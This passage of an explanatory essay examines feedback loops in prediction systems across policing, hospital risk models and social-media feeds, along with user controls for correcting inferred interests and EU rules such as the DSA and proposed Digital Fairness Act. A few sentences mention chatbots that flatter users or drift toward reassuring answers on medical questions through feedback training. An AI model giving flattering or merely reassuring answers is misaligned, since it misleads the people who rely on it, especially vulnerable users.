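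Reports from residents reduce the error because they don't depend on patrols. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the paper's formula gives the first area about 60 per cent of patrols, which is close to the correct share. This assumes that people report crime at its true rate everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that they don't.

The researchers also tested a correction that discards a larger share of the crimes discovered in heavily patrolled areas. Suppose police make 900 visits to one area and 100 to another, and find a crime on 10 per cent of visits to each, so they record 90 crimes in the first area and 10 in the second. The correction keeps 10 per cent of the crimes from the first area and 90 per cent from the second, leaving nine from each. This uses the same principle as dividing clicks by the chance of being noticed. In the simulations,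 the correction brought patrols close to the correct split.

These simulations show that the loop can occur, but they don't measure its effect in any city. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites a 2021 investigation that found that crime prediction systems such as PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. That pattern could come from a feedback loop, biased initial records, or both.

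### Clinical models that change their own evidence

Hospitals use models to predict which patients will deteriorate, but the treatment patients receive affects the data. *Predicting Acute Kidney Injury at Hospital Re-entry* (2018) describes a pneumonia study in which patients with asthma routinely received preferential care because asthma made them more vulnerable. A model trained on the results could treat asthma as a sign of low risk, even though the extra care had protected these patients.

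A model can also learn from what doctors already suspect. The Epic Sepsis Model warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that the model's success in identifying high-risk patients was 87 per cent overall. This fell to 63 per cent using only data from before doctors suspected sepsis, and to 53 per cent using only data from before they ordered a blood culture. Mirugwe concludes that the model had learned "clinician suspicion, not physiology". A warning is much less useful if it depends on signs that the doctor already suspects the problem.

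A feedback loop starts when a model's predictions affect treatment and developers retrain the model on the results. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds.

In the first example, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whom a model gives at least a 10 per cent chance of survival. The model gives 9 per cent to patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. When developers retrain the model on these deaths, its prediction for such patients falls to 0 per cent. ECMO may have improved since, but the hospital has no data on how these patients would do with it.

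The second kind makes a successful model look wrong. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 60 of 100 patients will develop dangerously low blood pressure without treatment, and doctors prevent half of these cases. Only 30 patients develop it, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If developers retrain it to predict 30 per cent, doctors who treat only patients with a predicted risk above 40 per cent will stop treating this group, and the number of cases will return to 60.

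Even high accuracy can hide harm. In a hypothetical case from van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, a cancer centre limits radiotherapy to patients with the best predicted survival, which means those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to the treatment. These survival rates are invented:

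| Six-month survival | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | Average for two equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| After: only slow-growing tumours do | 60% | 20% | 40% |

The AUC, a common accuracy measure, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Here it rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the policy widened the gap between the groups by letting more people die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such cases can arise under fairly ordinary conditions. They also show that if a model's predicted percentages match the outcomes both before and after doctors start using it, using it hasn't changed the outcomes, so it was useless for deciding treatment.

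Some of these patients might have died even with treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. The hospital can't tell the two apart from its records, which don't show what would have happened if doctors had acted differently.

Most of the evidence about retraining comes from simulations. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* summarises one based on 130,000 critical-care admissions, in which retraining a model after doctors had used it could make it worse. A model that helps prevent sepsis can also spoil the data for a later model that predicts death, since sepsis often precedes death. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study in which repeated updates could increase false alarms while the AUC looked stable. Retraining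 on the full history was more reliable than updating on recent data alone. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites a similar rise in false alarms when people rely too heavily on a model that later trains on the same cases.

Prediction can still help hospitals. Mirugwe describes another sepsis warning system, TREWS, which reduced deaths in a trial at several hospitals. Its developers worked closely with nurses and intensive-care doctors from the start.

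### The cases side by side

| | Music playlist | Insulin pump | Health-risk score | Predicted patrols | Survival prediction for ECMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one error | A skipped song | High or dangerously low glucose | Missing out on extra care | An unnecessary stop, or missed crime elsewhere | Possibly a death |
| Reversible? | At once | Often within hours | Only partly | Not if it leads to a criminal record | No |
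| People affected | Millions | One per device | Millions | Whole neighbourhoods | A small group of patients |
| Speed of feedback | Seconds | Minutes to hours | About a year | Days | Days to months |
| Who notices? | The listener | The user or a carer | Researchers, years later | Perhaps residents | Perhaps nobody |
| Who can override it? | The listener | The user or a carer | Doctors, in part | Police, but not residents | Doctors |
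| Is the result of the other choice visible? | Often, if the service tries another song | Partly, through later readings | Partly, in the records of patients not selected | Only in crimes that residents report | No, if nobody in the group gets ECMO |

The severity of an error doesn't predict how easily it can be corrected. A wrong insulin dose is much more dangerous than a bad song recommendation, but both tend to produce quick evidence of the mistake. The health-risk score injures nobody directly, yet its error persisted for years in a product used nationwide. Denying a patient ECMO is the worst of these cases, because the error can kill the patient and the death then appears to confirm the prediction.

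Noticing an error also helps only if people have the time and energy to respond, and false alarms make real ones easier to ignore. The boy's carers became less sensitive to repeated alarms, and staff at one health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

### Whether consumer errors are harmless

Many people would say that feeds and thermostats don't deserve the same concern as hospitals. The argument has four premises:

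1. Each error is small.
2. Users notice errors.
3. Errors don't add up.
4. Users can leave.

Nearly every wrong song and most wrong temperatures do little harm, but an average can hide rare, severe cases. If a product with 100 million users contributed to a severe outcome for one user in 10,000 (an illustrative rate, not an estimate for any product), 10,000 people would be affected. Philosophers disagree about whether many trivial harms can outweigh one grave harm, but this calculation doesn't depend on the answer because it counts only severe harms.

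A randomised test would need about 235,000 people in each group to reliably detect whether a new feature doubles the rate of a severe outcome from one in 10,000 to two. A large platform can run a test of that size, but few outside researchers can. The platform also has to record the outcome, which won't be in a log of clicks and viewing times.

Users notice some errors more easily than others. They notice a children's song in their playlist, but can't easily tell when something they would have liked is missing. They can also mistake a fault for a virtue, as participants did when they called flattering chatbots objective. Even when they feel physical discomfort, they may not recognise its cause, as with Liz's overheated room and her thermostat schedule.

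Errors from mis-attributed signals often accumulate. In the earlier example of the worried viewers, more data raised the system's confidence in an interest they didn't have. A feedback loop can then fill their feed with the topic.

*Users can leave.* Cancelling a music service is easier than changing hospitals, and people can't opt out of policing. Baumann gives another example from the Netherlands, where software for detecting childcare-benefit fraud led to false accusations against low-income and minority families. Those families had no other benefits system to switch to. But leaving a consumer product helps only those who recognise the problem, and it may not undo the effects, as the experiment with X's algorithm suggests. Children and tenants may also have to live with a thermostat somebody else chose.

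All four premises hold fairly well for a bad playlist, so there's little reason to regulate playlists like drugs. The argument fails when people extend it to every consumer product. A service can be harmless for nearly everyone and still contribute to thousands of serious injuries, especially if the people it harms are the least able to recognise the error or leave.

### Whether a feed can stand in for a hospital

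If the faults have the same structure, researchers might hope to study them cheaply in consumer products and apply the lessons elsewhere. The structure does carry over, sometimes exactly:

| Consumer case | High-stakes case | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| The top item gets more clicks | A heavily patrolled area gets more crime records | Exposure looks like appeal or crime |
| Watch time stands for preference | Medical spending stands for need | A convenient measure replaces the real goal |
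| Nobody touches the thermostat | A patient uses little care | Silence looks like satisfaction or health |
| A feed never shows gardening | A hospital never offers ECMO to one group | The other option produces no data |

Methods also carry over, as the correction for patrols shows. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) sorts feedback loops by whether a decision changes the person, the measurements taken of them, the outcome, or the selection of cases for later training. These categories can describe loops in a feed or a hospital.

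The evidence itself carries over less well, for several reasons. The first is that high-stakes settings produce much less of it. A short-video feed can collect 20 reactions from one person in ten minutes, while a hospital might treat 20 patients with a particular condition in a year. If each patient has a 9 per cent chance of surviving with treatment, there is a 15 per cent chance that none of the 20 will survive. A model updated on that year's results could then rate treatment as hopeless because of bad luck alone.

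Experiments are also much easier to run on a feed, which can replace one video with a random one and do the viewer little harm. A hospital can't casually withhold a life-saving treatment to improve its training data. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend randomly assigning whole hospitals or units to work with or without a model, but such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) proposes a way to estimate the effect of a continually changing model without random assignment, when treatment depends on whether a patient's risk score crosses a threshold.

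Regulation differs too. The US medical regulator lets developers submit a plan for future changes to a model. *PRIME 2.0* says the plan should describe the changes and how the developer will make them. *High Time for Pathology AI* advises laboratories to find the cause of a problem before retraining a model, and to keep a way of restoring the old version. X, by contrast, announced two changes to its ranking in one day. Still, medical oversight is weaker than this comparison suggests. Mirugwe reports that US regulators cleared 96.4 per cent of AI medical devices without evidence from clinical trials.

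A recommender system predicts what somebody will enjoy and then shows it to them, so the company wants its prediction to come true, whereas many clinical models predict a harm so that doctors can prevent it. If patients stop developing the sepsis that a model predicted, the hospital may have got better, but a feed has probably got worse if people stop finishing the videos it expected them to finish. If a company used its feed retraining methods in hospitals without allowing for this difference, retraining could count prevented cases as errors and remove warnings that were saving people.

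Consumer products are therefore useful for finding out how an error can arise and for testing whether a correction works in principle. They are a poor guide to how often the same error occurs in medicine or policing, how quickly anyone will detect it there, or whether retraining will fix it.

### Consumer products that reach people at risk

Whether a use is everyday or high-stakes depends on the person and the situation as well as the product. If a heating system's motion sensor fails to detect someone sitting still, the room usually just gets chilly for an hour. But if that person is frail and sits in the same chair all day, the cold could make them ill. A suggestion about divorce lawyers on a shared tablet is awkward in most homes but may be dangerous in one with a violent partner.

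Chatbots can receive everyday and high-stakes requests in the same conversation. A user might ask for a soup recipe and then whether to stop taking a medicine, and the same thumbs-up button appears under both answers. If the user approves of the second answer because it was reassuring, later training may favour reassurance where it could do serious harm. A test on average users might miss this fault, as with the simulated chatbot that misled only susceptible people.

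A feed that treats lingering as interest may respond to a sign of distress by showing more of what caused it. The European Commission's preliminary case against TikTok concerns videos that may be harmless one at a time but harmful in long sequences. An insulin pump, by contrast, responds to a sign of danger by giving less insulin, and does so only within limits.

Products in this position can affect people's health in some of the ways medicine can, but their developers get the kind of feedback an entertainment product provides. An engineer may see longer viewing times and no sign of illness, and there is usually no doctor or nurse between the feed and the viewer.

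A service that wants to treat people at risk differently has to identify them first, which is hard to do accurately. Suppose that one in 10,000 of a service's 100 million users is at serious risk, and that software correctly flags 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 9,000 people who are at risk and about a million who aren't, so fewer than one in 100 flagged users would be at risk. The company would also have to infer highly private facts about people's health from what they watch.

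Because of these false alarms, any response to a flag has to be mild enough to be acceptable to the million people who didn't need it. A limit that applies to everyone, like the cap on an insulin pump, avoids having to guess who is vulnerable, but some people will get less of something they wanted and could have enjoyed safely.

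## Correcting what a system has learned

Limiting repetition can protect people without changing what the system has inferred about them. Most products leave it to the user to remove a wrong inference.

*You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) describes someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness and watching explainer videos while a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and both of them move on, but the feed may keep showing content about the illness. The interest was real but specific to those two weeks, so this is a case of wrong occasion.

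Trattner, who studies news recommender systems, distinguishes correcting a profile from training it. Training adds another signal, which the system weighs against the others. A correction is an instruction with a defined effect that later behaviour doesn't cancel.

Suppose, for example, that a feed gives a topic one point for every video the reader finishes, subtracts 20 points for each press of "not interested", and recommends the topic whenever its score is above zero. After two weeks, the reader has finished 60 videos about an illness. Three presses bring the score down to zero, and the topic disappears. A week later the reader finishes one news report about a new treatment, the score rises to 1, and the illness is back in the feed. If the reader had been able to block the topic until the end of the year, it would have stayed out of the feed until then, whatever its score.

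### Three requirements

Trattner proposes three rules for platforms:

1. When someone explicitly pauses or removes a topic, the instruction should last for its stated time unless they deliberately change it.
2. People should be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing the useful parts of their profile.
3. The platform should explain how it will choose recommendations afterwards.

A platform could still adapt how it applies a "show less" request to the user's later behaviour, as long as it makes that clear. But seeing less of a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are different requests, and a single "not interested" button doesn't distinguish between them. Trattner also wants pausing a topic not to affect search, so that someone who has paused disaster videos can still look up a newspaper's coverage of a flood.

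The first rule could backfire if people forget what they asked for. Someone who excludes an illness from their feed indefinitely may develop it years later and never find out why the feed doesn't mention it. A pause with an end date avoids this, but people who never want to see the topic again have to renew their request.

The system also has to recognise the topic. Trattner accepts that it will make mistakes, and wants the interface to show how it interpreted a request so that the user can correct it. The mistakes could be frequent. Kaplan and colleagues used a language model to pick out videos by topic for their TikTok audit, and it missed about 21 per cent of the cooking videos that human raters identified. A filter with the same accuracy would let through about one unwanted video in five. The audit used an old model that read only the text attached to each video, so a platform should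 be able to do better, but a request like "anything that reminds me of my friend's illness" is harder to define than cooking.

### What today's controls do

Most "not interested" buttons work by training the system. On X, pressing the button is one of the actions the ranking formula predicts, and it carries a large negative weight. Facebook introduced "Show more" and "Show less" in 2022 and later renamed them "Interested" and "Not interested", according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). When Meta brought the same choice to Reels, its short videos, Social Media Today quoted the company as saying a press would change the ranking only "temporarily".

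Other controls act on different parts of the system:

| Control | What it does | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| "Show less" on a Reel | Lowers the ranking of that video and similar ones | The effect is temporary |
| TikTok's topic controls | Adjust how often a subject appears | They don't remove it entirely |
| TikTok's keyword filters | Block videos that contain chosen words | Creators can use other words |
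| Your Algorithm on Facebook | Lets people edit a list of their inferred interests | An added topic gets extra weight only for a time |
| Instagram's reset | Starts recommendations afresh | Personalisation begins again from later behaviour |
| Meta's chronological feeds | Show the newest posts from followed accounts | They don't correct the inferred interests |

The biggest recent change is that people can now write their requests. Meta announced this for Facebook on 13 October 2026. The feature, called Your Algorithm, started on Instagram with Reels in December 2025 and reached Instagram's main feed in June 2026, according to *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом* ("Facebook gives users more control over its algorithm"; Сизов, 2026). Trattner points out that people may find writing a request easier than finding the right settings, for example if they want fewer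 disaster videos but still want their local newspaper.

According to Сизов, Facebook may also ask people what they liked or disliked about a post, which could help it avoid attributing their reactions to the wrong motive.

Recommendations can change within the same session, but Meta says it combines written requests with its existing signals. By Trattner's definition, this is closer to training than to correction. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, reports that when someone adds an interest, Facebook gives it extra weight for a limited period. The limit is defensible because a new interest has no history, and a temporary boost works like exploration, letting Facebook show the topic and record how the person reacts. But if the person doesn't react in time, the request may lapse without their knowing.

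The same approach would not suit a request to remove a topic. If the removal works, the person sees nothing on the topic and so produces no new evidence of disliking it, while the old record of interest remains. The system therefore has to store the request as a rule rather than relearn the dislike from behaviour.

Written requests also raise a privacy problem when they are public. Threads, Meta's text-based network, lets people make requests to its algorithm in a post, a feature that Meta's *User Control* lists as "Dear Algo". Someone who asks for fewer videos about divorce or miscarriage reveals something about their life to their followers.

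A full reset suits someone whose profile is wrong in many ways. On Instagram, people can reset their recommendations without unfollowing anyone. For the reader with the healthy friend, a reset would probably clear the illness from their profile, since they have stopped reading about it, but it would also discard everything the system had learned correctly. A reset does less for people who keep doing what caused the problem. If Sam reset the feed but kept lingering on breakup videos, the invented rule in that example would raise the videos' share of the feed from 5 per cent to 77 per cent by the fourth day.

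Changing a person's profile also does not change the shared model. The reader's two weeks of viewing may already have helped train the model that serves everyone. If many people watched because they were worried, the model will have learned to treat their worry as interest. To correct that, the company has to filter the data and retrain, as OpenAI did to get rid of ChatGPT's goblins.

### Testing whether a correction lasts

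Trattner suggests testing controls over time. The tests would check whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date, whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline, and whether people can understand the feed they get instead and change their minds.

In Kaplan and colleagues' audit, "not interested" usually reduced a topic more than skipping did, which answers part of the second question. Some runs showed no difference, but the researchers could easily have missed one because each comparison used 400 videos per method and a strict statistical test. If the topic's true share had been 10 per cent with skipping and 5 per cent with the button, such a test would have missed the difference nearly half the time.

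The audit's relapse stage, in which some accounts began watching a topic again after rejecting it, comes close to testing whether the "not interested" button is binding. Among accounts that had only skipped videos, the topic returned in all five cooking runs but in only two of the five sports betting runs. It returned less often among accounts that had used the button, but it did return in some cases, so later viewing can outweigh the button. The relapsing accounts watched every video they detected on the topic, so the audit can't show whether watching just one would be enough.

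Even a measurable effect may be smaller than people expect from a button labelled "not interested". Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which TikTok users complained that the button didn't work. Those users may have wanted the topic to vanish, in which case a fall from 30 videos in 100 to five would still disappoint them.

Audit findings go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that earlier audits of the platform were hard to reproduce and that their results held only for a short time. Companies can also change how a control works without renaming it, so a single successful audit is weak evidence about how the control will work a year later.

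### People who steer their feeds

Many users try to influence the system through their ordinary behaviour rather than relying on the official controls. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The interviewees searched for subjects they wanted to see more of, clicked on posts to get others like them, and quickly skipped posts they disliked. Li and colleagues call this "intentional implicit feedback". It looks like ordinary behaviour in the log, but the person means it as an instruction. People often used it to make their feeds more varied, and used explicit buttons for purposes such as reducing inappropriate content.

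*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) tested in a laboratory whether people change their behaviour to influence what an algorithm recommends. Participants who heard that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who heard that it relied mainly on viewing time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapted their behaviour for this purpose in everyday life. Some said they ignored content they liked because they didn't want too much of it later.

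Skips are harder to interpret when people sometimes skip videos they would normally watch, just for variety. Suppose 1,000 people see a cat video, and half of them like cats. Normally 10 per cent of the cat lovers skip it and 60 per cent of the others do, so 300 of the 350 people who skip, or 86 per cent, don't like cats. If the cat lovers start skipping 40 per cent of the time to get some variety, 500 people skip, and only 60 per cent of them don't like cats. A system that still uses the 86 per cent figure will wrongly treat many cat lovers as if they no longer liked cats.

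A deliberate skip contains information about what the person wants next, but the system mis-attributes it by treating it as a judgement of the video. If people could ask for more variety and rely on getting it, they would have less reason to skip videos they like, and the company would get cleaner data.

People can also steer the system in the wrong direction, because most have to guess how it works. TikTok gives reasons for its recommendations, but *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* describes a study in which these were often very generic or mentioned things the account had never done, such as commenting on a similar video. Better explanations would help people steer, but they would also change the data. Now that X has published a high weight for copying a link, someone who reads about it may copy links just to influence their feed, which would make copying weaker evidence that a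 post is worth sharing.

### What European law says

European rules on recommendations and persuasive design now include laws in force, voluntary guidance and proposals. The table follows Trattner's account of the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the guidelines on protecting minors. Its coverage of the Digital Fairness Act (DFA) draws on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) and Domínguez de Olazábal's *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026).

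| Rule | Status | What it asks of companies |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 27 | In force | Explain the main parameters of recommender systems and any ways to influence them. If there are several ways of ordering content, let people choose and change the option directly |
| DSA, Article 38 | In force, for designated very large platforms and search engines | Offer at least one option without profiling for each recommender system |
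| Guidelines on minors, 2025 | Voluntary, but the Commission considers them when it assesses compliance with the DSA | Offer complete, permanent feed resets, and feedback with swift, direct and lasting effects |
| DFA, Article 12 | Proposed | Don't target adverts by profiling at people known to be minors, or by using sensitive data such as health |
| DFA, Article 13 | Proposed | Don't use profiling to set personal prices in ways likely to harm people known to be minors or vulnerable |
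| DFA, Article 17 | Proposed | Largely, provide an off switch for features such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and certain AI interactions |

The two articles in force do little for the reader in Trattner's example. Article 27 requires a platform to explain the controls it has, but not to add one for removing an interest. Article 38 lets the reader leave the personalised feed altogether, but that means losing all personalisation to remove one topic. Trattner notes that neither article provides a general right to a reset.

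The guidelines on minors come closest to Trattner's first requirement, because they recommend that feedback have lasting effects. Trattner wants to develop that principle for users of all ages and sees the DFA as a chance to add protections.

The European Commission published its DFA proposal on 11 November 2026, two days before Trattner's article described the DFA as still in preparation. *Making your online experience fairer* (European Commission, 2026) announced the package that includes the proposal. It isn't law yet, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions. If they adopt it as it stands, it will replace an older directive on unfair commercial practices and apply 12 months after it enters into force. The Commission could then fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover.

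Articles 12 and 13 protect minors and, for prices, vulnerable people only when the company knows "with reasonable certainty" that they belong to these groups, and companies don't have to collect more data to find out. Article 12 omits a general ban on personalised adverts that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes was part of the option the Commission preferred in its impact assessment.

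Article 17 also uses the term "addictive design". *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) observes that the DFA and the KIDS Act, another recent proposal, are the first EU legislative texts to use this term in their operative provisions. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the DFA also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". This matters for feeds because people can spend hours on them without buying anything.

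But none of these three articles would let the reader correct a profile. Articles 12 and 13 are about adverts and prices, and an off switch for autoplay stops the next video from starting automatically but doesn't change which video comes next.

### Controls or safer defaults

Controls let people adjust their feeds to suit their own wishes. One person may find videos about an illness upsetting and another may rely on them, and neither the company nor a regulator can easily tell the two people apart.

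Few people use the controls for correcting what a system has learned. Kaplan and colleagues cite research in which people rarely adopted such features because of problems with effectiveness and usability, and Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that only a small percentage of users give explicit feedback. Trattner wants better controls but acknowledges that they can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

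The campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) would prioritise defaults, and its *Breaking the extractive digital business model* calls for fairness "by design and by default". EDRi policy adviser Domínguez de Olazábal welcomes parts of the Digital Fairness Act (DFA) but objects that it still expects people to protect themselves from practices that companies deliberately design, test and profit from. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, also trace harmful designs to the incentives of businesses that depend on engagement. Those incentives give a company little reason to make its off switch easy to find.

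Domínguez de Olazábal compares Article 17 to the rules on cookies. Companies made consent needlessly difficult, and people's annoyance became an argument against privacy law. Article 29 of the proposal guards against this by banning any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. The DFA would also ban deliberately complicated ways of refusing something. Whether these provisions work will depend on enforcement, and even a simple switch only helps people who decide to use it. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how somebody responds to commercial pressure. Someone in that state may also be less likely to look for a setting.

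The Commission considered requiring companies to turn attention-maximising features off by default for everyone. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, it rejected this partly over concerns about disrupting business models and consumers' experience. In the Commission's public consultation, 58 per cent of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted users to have to opt in to such features. The figure is limited evidence of what users want, because it leaves out respondents who opposed action, and people who answer consultations may not be typical users.

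The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and other technology companies opposed the DFA in the public consultation, arguing that existing EU law already covers these harms. They are partly right, because the DSA already bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate people. But that ban applies only to online platforms and excludes practices covered by older consumer and data protection law. The DFA's version would apply to any trader with an online interface.

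Changing a default also makes things worse for people who liked the original setting. Suppose 1,000 people each see 100 videos a month about an illness, and 700 of them no longer want to. A highly effective control removes 85 per cent of the videos for anyone who uses it, but only 5 per cent of the 700 do. That prevents 2,975 of the 70,000 unwanted views, or about 4 per cent. A default that halves the topic for everyone prevents 35,000 unwanted views, but it also removes 15,000 that the other 300 people wanted. They can change the setting back, but if only 5 per cent do, they recover 750 views. Because few people change their settings, a control has little effect and most people keep the default they are given. The choice between the two therefore depends on how bad the unwanted videos are and how much people would miss the wanted ones.

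Turning off personalisation by default would be a much bigger step than turning off autoplay. Trattner values recommender systems for finding reporting and ideas that people would otherwise miss. A feed without profiling still needs some rule for choosing what to show, and that rule may have faults too. In the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, chronological feeds contained more content from untrustworthy sources. The X experiment suggested that switching the algorithm off also doesn't undo its earlier effects, because people keep following the accounts they started following while it was on.

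A milder default would let a sudden interest fade. If the feed in the scoring example halved its points every week, the 60 from the fortnight of worry would fall below four within a month without the reader doing anything. A new hobby would also fade if the person took a month off, though they could easily start it again. But the points fall this quickly only if the reader stops finishing videos about the illness, and the feed will keep offering them until the score reaches zero. The feed would therefore have to cut back on the topic before it had clear evidence that the reader had lost interest.
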